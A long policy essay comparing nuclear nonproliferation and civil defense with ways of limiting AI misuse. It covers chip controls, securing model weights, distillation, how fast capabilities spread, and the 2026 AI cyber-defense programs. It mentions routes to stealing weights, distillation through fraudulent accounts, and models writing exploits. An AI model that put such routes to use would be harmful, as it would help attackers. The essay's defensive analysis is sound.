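One way to judge a restriction is to multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the percentage of the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the percentage of legitimate value it removes. Suppose legitimate use does ten times as much good as misuse does harm, and a restriction prevents 60 percent of the harm and 3 percent of the good. The ratios are 0.1 and 20, and their product is 2, so the restriction prevents twice as much harm as good. Controls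 on highly enriched uranium do well on this measure, because most research reactors can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb. Controls on pathogens do worse, because doctors and vaccine researchers need samples.

In their view, restricting capabilities makes sense when action at the other stages is not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which are difficult to defend against. Missile defense may make a confrontation more likely, and relying on retaliation risks escalation. Governments therefore try to keep the weapons from spreading.

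The example is right about blast but ignores fallout, from which shelters offered cheap protection. More importantly, a weapon may be both hard to defend against and impossible to deny. By 1964 Soviet warheads met all three of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, but the Soviet Union already had the warheads. The conditions are good reasons to want a restriction, but a government also needs something it can control and some confidence that the control will last.

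In Anderljung and Hazell's AI examples, the best place to intervene depends on which controls are available. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program, and within hours the program, running on a 2015 laptop, had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict access to such programs, but they expect controls on making the chemicals to matter more. They think the best protection against fraudulent emails tailored to one person may be a filter at the receiving end, which does not need to determine whether AI wrote the message.

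### Comparing the four threats

The table below gives rough ratings for the nuclear and biological cases. A bottleneck is something an attacker needs and a government can control, and leakage is the spread of access despite the controls. Denial is the better investment when the bottleneck is strong and leakage is slow. Long warning, treatable injuries and preparations with peacetime benefits each favor reducing the damage. Peacetime benefits matter because voters are more likely to keep paying for preparations that they see working. Warning that comes while a state is still building its first bomb favors denial instead, since it mainly helps other governments stop the program.

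Neither denying weapons nor reducing their damage works well against superpower war. Governments relied mainly on deterrence, which reduces the number of willing attackers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a few people can start a nuclear war and leave little chance to respond, while an epidemic grows in many steps, which gives more chances to stop it.

| | Superpower war | New nuclear states | One terrorist bomb | Biological attack |
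| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | None: the enemy has the bombs | Strong: enrichment or reprocessing plants | Very strong: the group must steal or buy material | Weak, except for smallpox |
| Leakage | Complete | Slow: nine nuclear states after eight decades | Slow so far: most seizures involve grams | Fast: skills and equipment keep spreading |
| Warning time | Minutes for missiles, perhaps days in a crisis | Often years, while the state builds its plants | Possibly none before the blast, minutes or more before fallout | Often days between infection and illness |
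| Treatability | Low for blast, good for light fallout | Low for blast, but a new arsenal is small | Low near the blast, high for fallout | High if a drug or vaccine exists |
| Peacetime benefit of preparing | Low to moderate: help in floods and storms | Low to moderate, for the same reason | Moderate: alerts and burn care help in other disasters | High: the same tools work against natural outbreaks |

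## Does AI have anything like fissile material?

Denial works best when every attacker needs something scarce that a government can find and guard. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder relays a recent warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the most powerful AI systems may be starting to look like weaponizable nuclear material. Amodei was comparing dangers, but uranium is also unusually easy to control, and AI could be just as dangerous yet harder to control.

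### A plan to guard chips, weights and use

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually full case for controlling AI as governments control nuclear material. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rival superpowers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also want to limit what terrorists and small pariah states can obtain, because these actors are less predictable.

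A terrorist group could train a dangerous model, get a copy of someone else's, or use prompts to get help from a company's hosted model. The plan tries to block all of these routes, because blocking only one would lead the group to try another.

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium to stop the group from training its own model. Few companies can make the chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centers. A seller would need a license naming the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Officials would use visits and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still in the data centers, and satellite images to look for undeclared sites. They would also verify that old chips were scrapped, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

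Unlike uranium, chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can exchange signals with several computers at known locations. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach one of them and return, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from that computer, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but not closer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to identify the country. The chip could shut down if it was somewhere it wasn't allowed, or if its owner failed to renew a digital license.

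They want model weights secured well enough to stop terrorists, as well as employees who believe everyone should have the technology. They do not try to keep out a superpower's best spies, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and because they consider a public release more dangerous than theft by a rival government. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

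For hosted models, companies would train the models to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and check who their customers are. A virologist could get fuller access after proving a legitimate need. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would share legal responsibility if someone used their models to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues expect every layer of protection to miss some misuse and rely on the next layer to catch it.

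### Comparing the candidates

| | Fissile material | Chips | Model weights | Access to a hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can officials count it? | Yes, within measurement error | Yes, if owners report every sale | No, because a theft leaves the original in place | Partly: the company sees accounts and requests |
| Can an attacker copy it? | No | No | Yes, almost for free | Partly, by training another model on the answers |
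| Does using it consume it? | Yes, in an explosion | No, though chips age | No | No, but the company can close the account |
| Can an attacker hide it? | Yes, in small amounts | Yes, in small clusters | Yes, on a few disk drives | Yes, behind a false identity |
| Can something else replace it? | No | Partly: better methods need fewer chips | Yes, another developer can train an equal | Yes, an open-weight model of equal ability |

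Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. They are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers and do not collect as powder inside pipes. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider the need for a scarce physical input the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

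A chip is a machine for making models, which puts it closer to a centrifuge than to uranium. A terrorist with a stolen centrifuge still has to enrich uranium, while one who downloads a finished model needs very little equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Seven data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, and a single server often has eight. A terrorist could also rent the chips by the hour.

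### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls target a rival state, so they affect terrorists mainly by slowing Chinese companies that might release the weights of a dangerous model. That could still matter a lot, because nobody can recall the weights after a release.

Commercial interest has weakened the rules, as it did in nuclear trade. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is much faster than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The following month, the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match. Nuclear exporters also put a valuable relationship ahead of a general rule when they exempted India in 2008.

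Smugglers get around the controls that remain. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that chips are barely tracked, although they should be easy to count.

In December 2025, American prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of an invented company, in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China and alleged that they had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more inspectors and chips that report their location. Both measures would help against this kind of smuggling, but a Chinese company can also rent chips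 in a foreign data center without moving any of them.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

Model weights are much harder to control than chips once they leave the company that trained them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. One leaked model can serve any number of attackers, whereas 25 kg of stolen uranium-235 is roughly enough for one bomb.

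The size of the files helps the defender somewhat before a theft. At 100 megabits a second, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. If a company limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the theft takes about nine days, and someone may notice. Anthropic has limited outgoing traffic from its systems for this reason. An employee with direct access to the storage might get around such a limit.

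Outside attackers could steal the weights in many other ways. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 methods, from exploiting ordinary software flaws to bribery and physical break-ins. They judged that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues accepts the risk of theft by such states, but it depends on the government that steals the weights to keep them from everyone else. That government would have good reasons to guard them, though its security may be no better than the victim's.

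A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers exceed. Anthropic can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it cannot stop providing answers because its business is selling them.

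Distillation does not turn just any weak model into a strong one. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that early imitations of ChatGPT copied its style well enough to impress human judges at first, but gained little ability on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The Chinese companies already had capable models and many chips, so distillation could save them time and research. A terrorist group would have much less to build on.

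### No low-enriched version of AI

Controls on use have to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Klyman and Piliero argue that this separation is much easier for nuclear technology. A power plant can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb, and the United States has cooperation agreements with nearly 50 countries meant to keep civilian programs away from enrichment and reprocessing. AI has no similar dividing line. A model that helps a chemist design a medicine might help someone else make a nerve agent, and a program that writes marketing emails can also write propaganda.

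Calling reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade unique to bomb-making overstates the contrast with AI. Japan built a large reprocessing plant for civilian fuel, and some research reactors still run on highly enriched uranium. The centrifuges that make fuel for power plants can also make material for bombs. The line between civilian and military use is a matter of degree, but inspectors can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched to 4 percent or 60 percent without knowing what its owner intends to do with it.

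In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to make something like low-enriched fuel by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of small open-weight models. The models remained about as good at other tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. This makes the safeguard far more durable than a trained refusal, which a user can easily remove. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question. The method also looks less promising for cyberattacks, because repairing software requires understanding the same flaws that attackers exploit.

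Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should focus on limiting behavior because they cannot contain the technology. As examples, they cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Such agreements may restrain states that fear retaliation or want something in return, but they offer little protection from terrorist groups, which were the reason for guarding the technology.

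A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, adds that nuclear controls never depended on tracking material alone. American pressure and protection also stopped weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan, and cost stopped those in Sweden and Switzerland. Neither would do much against AI misuse, because the United States can't use an alliance to restrain a criminal gang and the cost of using a given AI capability keeps falling.

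Like the works that Hatz reviews, the essay points to the leading role of private companies and the lack of an AI Hiroshima. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, puts more weight on how easily people can copy, transfer and adapt models. Copying seems the more basic problem. A frightened government could take over the companies, as the United States ran its own bomb program, but could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

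### Toner's shrinking bomb

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could enable catastrophic attacks, but she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that long-term controls would be both ineffective and oppressive. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack the power grid. Frontier models need more computing power every year, so their developers are few and easy to find. The first developer to reach a fixed capability has to spend a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Terrorist misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because an attacker does not care whether a better model exists.

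Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains about three grams of uranium a ton. At that concentration, 25 kg of uranium-235 is spread through more than a million tons of soil. If a bomb needed only 25 grams, about 1,200 tons would be enough, and a plot 28 meters square dug one meter deep would supply it. In reality this is impossible because a chain reaction dies out in too small a piece of uranium. AI has no known minimum of this kind, or at least developers have not reached one.

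We can work through the same process for chips. The number needed to train a model is the total number of calculations divided by the number one chip performs in the time available. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁵ calculations, and a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second for 90 days. The developer then needs about 3,200 chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 400 chips would be enough after two years and 50 after four.

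| Government watches every cluster of at least | Time until a smaller cluster is enough |
| --- | --- |
| 1,600 chips | 8 months |
| 400 chips | 2 years |
| 50 chips | 4 years |
| 6 chips | About 6 years |

Each halving of the threshold adds only eight months, and it covers many more owners who have done nothing wrong. Few organizations have 1,600 advanced chips in one place, but many universities and small companies have 50. Faster chips would shorten these times, and a slowdown in research would lengthen them. The historical rate may not hold for the newest training methods.

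### How quickly capabilities have spread

Recent measurements support Toner's main claim. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Toner wrote in 2025 that a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The best open-weight models need more than a laptop, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can afford a server.

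Smaller models soon match the performance of earlier leading systems. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best systems of six to twelve months earlier. Prices for hosted models have fallen even faster. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance on one test dropped from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, halving about every three months.

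These figures come largely from standard tests, which developers may tune models to do well on. An open-weight model that matches an older closed one on an exam may be less reliable over a long cyberattack. The gap also depends partly on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese, to publish their best work. If they stopped, the gap could widen to a year or more. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that company heads can make such decisions alone, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch. A government that wanted to influence those decisions would have to regulate the companies, since chip export controls would only slow the companies down.

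### What scarce chips and delay can still achieve

Toner considers chip controls useless for keeping eight chips out of someone's basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. Such clusters produce the new capabilities, so controlling the clusters can slow development. The number of chips an attacker has also limits the scale of an attack. A group with one server can run a capable model, but it cannot run thousands of copies against thousands of targets unless it rents or hijacks more computers.

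Delay is also valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare, and Toner is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues on this than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. Their proposed ban on open-weight AI virologists has no end date, but they also say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen society's defenses. Toner supports limited efforts to postpone wide availability. They still disagree about how much surveillance an extra year of delay is worth. By the chip calculation above, the first two years would require fairly little surveillance, while the fifth and sixth would require very intrusive surveillance.

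Once a capable model is available, a cyberattacker needs little more than computers and a target with a flaw. A biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model can explain a procedure, but the attacker must still do the lab work, and companies that screen DNA orders may refuse to supply the DNA.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of how much practical skill matters. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the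 internet-only group.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Because so few people in either group finished, it could easily have missed a smaller effect, and it did not test people who already had training.

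AI helped much more with work on a computer. In another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results make sense if knowledge is becoming easy to obtain while laboratory skill is still scarce. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of a barrier the lack of laboratory skill still is.

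## Can society be hardened against AI misuse better than cities were against bombs?

If a dangerous AI capability reaches open-weight models within months, a government will soon achieve little by restricting access alone. It can still try to reduce the harm attackers do, as civil defense tried to. Civil defense lapsed in the United States and Britain for several reasons, some of which may not apply to AI. Cyberattacks offer the best test of this approach so far, because in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to models that are very good at finding software flaws.

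### The case for adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given how far it has spread. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Denial acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, so that fewer people try. Defence might mean using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

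Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They want companies to release powerful models in stages so that society has time to adapt.

Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Companies can lengthen it by delaying a model's release, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous capabilities before they arrive. She would use the time to educate the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools on the best models before attackers have equally good ones, and plan for recovery from a large attack. She thinks defenders with the newest model may in some cases simply beat attackers with older ones, as some people have suggested to her, but she treats this as only one part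 of the preparations.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that denial is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defenses. Resilience spreads defenses among many organizations. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run but think the gap between the best models and those anyone can use is at most a few months.

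One of their precedents is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because the newest AI models can also write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. A fuzzer usually reports only a crash, and a skilled person must still write the exploit.

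### The head start of 2026

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was withholding from the public. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organizations could use the model at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, some of them in industries such as power, water and health care.

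Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The update does not give the total number of flaws the partners fixed.

There are fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, then reports flaws to the maintainers, the programmers (often volunteers) who look after each project. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

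| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The stages are not strictly sequential, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The figure of 629 fixes is in doubt, because VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has been skeptical of Glasswing from the start, but both numbers come from Anthropic, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

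In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. At that point, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average over finished repairs would leave out the unfixed ones. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

The backlog's growth is a better guide to speed. The dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 629 eight weeks later, or about 26 fixes a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws they already know about. The models added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws in the same eight weeks.

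Some of those reports are wrong or hardly matter, so the useful backlog is smaller. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But a newer Anthropic service leaves the checking to maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of its reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck. Programmers have examined curl's code unusually closely for years, so other projects may find more of the reports useful.

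Repairs go much faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. Businesses using an Anthropic tool on their own software fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. In September it said that a group of testers would get access first and that other defenders would follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies, according to Fortune (2026).

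In November OpenAI gave some approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. The model also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown, but notes that there has been little independent verification. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that other fixes were still in progress.

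The Firefox result suggests that defenders will have to find and fix flaws again with each new generation of models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with help from Mythos Preview in the spring, and a newer model still found 81 serious ones by the autumn. An attacker with an equally good model might have found them too.

Restrictions have also hindered defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests. On one OpenAI test of writing exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while the version of Astra available through Daybreak Blue refused all of them. Some security researchers complain that such limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak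 Red customers* (2026). As a compromise, Anthropic lets business customers have its Mythos 5 model scan code they own, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested fixes and cannot give the model other instructions, SecurityWeek reports.

### How soon attackers catch up

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI took only about three months. In September it placed Astra at its highest level of cyber capability, but it did not release the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which implies that one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Franco claimed in Small Wars Journal in September that companies were already using Chinese open-weight models with "Mythos-like" capabilities, but he gave no measurements.

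Attackers have also started to automate their work. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The flaws Anthropic found seem to have done little damage so far. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 publicly cataloged flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

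### Cheap fixes and cheap attacks

Missile defense failed its cost test because adding missiles was cheaper than stopping them. Software fixes start with a large cost advantage. A shelter program needs a separate place for each person, at about 1,400 francs each in Switzerland, whereas a maintainer can fix a software flaw once and a billion computers can use the fix at almost no extra cost. The fix also stops every attacker who would have used that flaw.

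However, finding flaws is becoming cheap for attackers too. OpenAI's Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. That is about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws, and an attacker with an equally good model might pay about the same.

An attacker also needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose the defenders have fixed 90 percent of the flaws in a program, and an attacker finds ten at random. The chance that all ten are already fixed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the attacker gets in 65 percent of the time. If the defenders have fixed 99 percent, the attacker gets in only 10 percent of the time. Much of the protection therefore comes from the last repairs, whereas the first and cheapest fallout shelters would have saved the most people per dollar. Adding a second, independent barrier also helps a great deal. If 90 percent of the flaws in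 each barrier are fixed and the attacker finds ten in each, the attacker gets through both 42 percent of the time.

People must also install the fixes, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the computers still unprotected install the fix. If attackers need 30 days to turn the published fix into an exploit, half the computers are still exposed when the attacks start. If AI shortens that to one day, about 98 percent are exposed. Automatic updates would remove most of this problem for phones and browsers.

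They would do much less for a power plant, where an operator may have to test a fix for months and wait for a planned shutdown to install it. In a mock power plant, GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in the software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. For such sites, Franco recommends backup procedures that work without computers. He thinks the operators of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, may have failed to plan for a manual shutdown and restart before criminals attacked its business systems in 2021. Manual procedures have to be written and practiced at each site, which makes them more like shelters than software fixes.

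### The other causes of decline

Short warning is less of a problem with AI misuse than it was with missiles, because the adaptation buffer gives defenders months to prepare for a new capability. City residents would have had minutes after radar detected a missile. But an individual cyberattack may still come without warning, and it could strike many places at once. Franco points out that American regions usually help one another after a disaster, and that simultaneous attacks could leave each community to cope alone. Plans for a single terrorist bomb depend on such help from neighboring cities.

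The benefits of better cybersecurity are much easier to see than those of a fallout shelter. Criminals attack companies and hospitals every day, so a defense bought against a future AI-assisted attack also reduces present losses. At one bank participating in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million fraudulent transfer. But preventing a rare and much larger attack leaves little evidence, as the argument over VulnCheck's two exploited flaws shows.

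Divided responsibility is probably a worse problem for software than it was for civil defense. A volunteer may write code that a manufacturer puts into medical equipment and sells to a hospital. If the code has a flaw, the volunteer has to fix it, the manufacturer has to pass on the fix, and the hospital has to install it. None of them bears all the consequences of a failure. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the capacity to defend themselves.

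Switzerland dealt with a similar problem by making builders responsible for shelters. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act likewise gives manufacturers legal duties for the security of the digital products they sell. Its rules on reporting vulnerabilities were due to take effect on September 11, 2026, according to TNW (2026). Such a law can stay in force when public interest fades, but just as the Swiss rules did nothing for older houses, it does nothing for old equipment, which will remain in use for years.

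Public disbelief is less of an obstacle to software security than it was to civil defense. Most people can accept a security update without thinking about a disaster, whereas a family digging a shelter had to believe both that war might come and that they could survive it. The skepticism now comes from experts who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. That suspicion is reasonable, because the companies also sell the defense. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers security sales a critical source of revenue. Skepticism among software maintainers is also a practical problem, because they may ignore a serious vulnerability report if most earlier ones were worthless.

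The last objection to defense was that it could look like preparation for an attack. A fix for Linux doesn't look like that, because rival countries also use Linux and get the same protection. Searching for flaws is more ambiguous, because a government with early access to a restricted model could report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying and sabotage, and its rivals could not easily tell which. Releasing public fixes promptly would reassure rivals most, but it would take away some of the tools the government's own hackers use.

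### Biological defense is slower

A biological countermeasure takes longer to deploy than a software update. After scientists design a vaccine, companies must test it, manufacture every dose and get it to people who are willing to take it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months, longer than recent gaps between closed and open-weight models. A short buffer favors defenses that a government can build before it knows which pathogen to expect. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can quickly expand production.

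Some obstacles to a biological attack, such as obtaining the materials, would remain even if every AI model were public. Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen these obstacles by screening DNA orders more carefully and tracking access to dangerous materials. They would also have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these controls.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to helping beginners create known biological threats. The American response since then has been poor. The government missed its deadline for new DNA screening rules, and the president's next budget request proposed cutting money for developing and stockpiling countermeasures. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that the danger has arrived more slowly than OpenAI expected,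 so the government may have had extra time that it did not use.

### Can preparation keep up?

Critics of the resilience strategy can point out that its own success stories took decades. AI Resilience's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, uses road safety as an example. Deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to measures such as seat belts, crumple zones and speed limit enforcement. But cars had been common for decades by then. Bernardi and colleagues also note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood. An adaptation buffer of several months would allow for only a small part of such an effort.

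Toner concedes much of this. The buffer might be too short, or power and water companies might find it too hard to change their security practices. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already released to the public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She claims only that her strategy is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely, not that it will prevent a catastrophe.

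Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience needs only normal policymaking, in which Congress passes and funds laws, agencies work together, and officials quickly send information to the people who need it. But they also say that the federal government is bad at these things after decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions. Restricting a few companies looks attractive because a president can do it alone. Their argument that denial will become less effective over time is convincing, but it does not follow that a government unable to pay for shelters in the 1960s will now secure thousands of hospitals and water systems. Software does at least let the government do part of the job centrally.

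Companies have made some of the largest new commitments so far. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The 2021 infrastructure law gave state and local governments $1 billion for cybersecurity over four years. The sums are not equivalent, because OpenAI sets the price of its product and the subsidy cannot be used to hire people to install fixes. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, partly because fixes had fallen so far behind the discovery of flaws, TNW reports.

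The federal record is mixed. The June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws. A year earlier, the administration had asked Congress to cut nearly $500 million, about a sixth, from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, members of Congress had sent a letter that only recommended better coordination on cyber risks. Neither spending nor the number of fixes fully measures protection. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once a maintainer releases the repair, even if no hospital has installed it.
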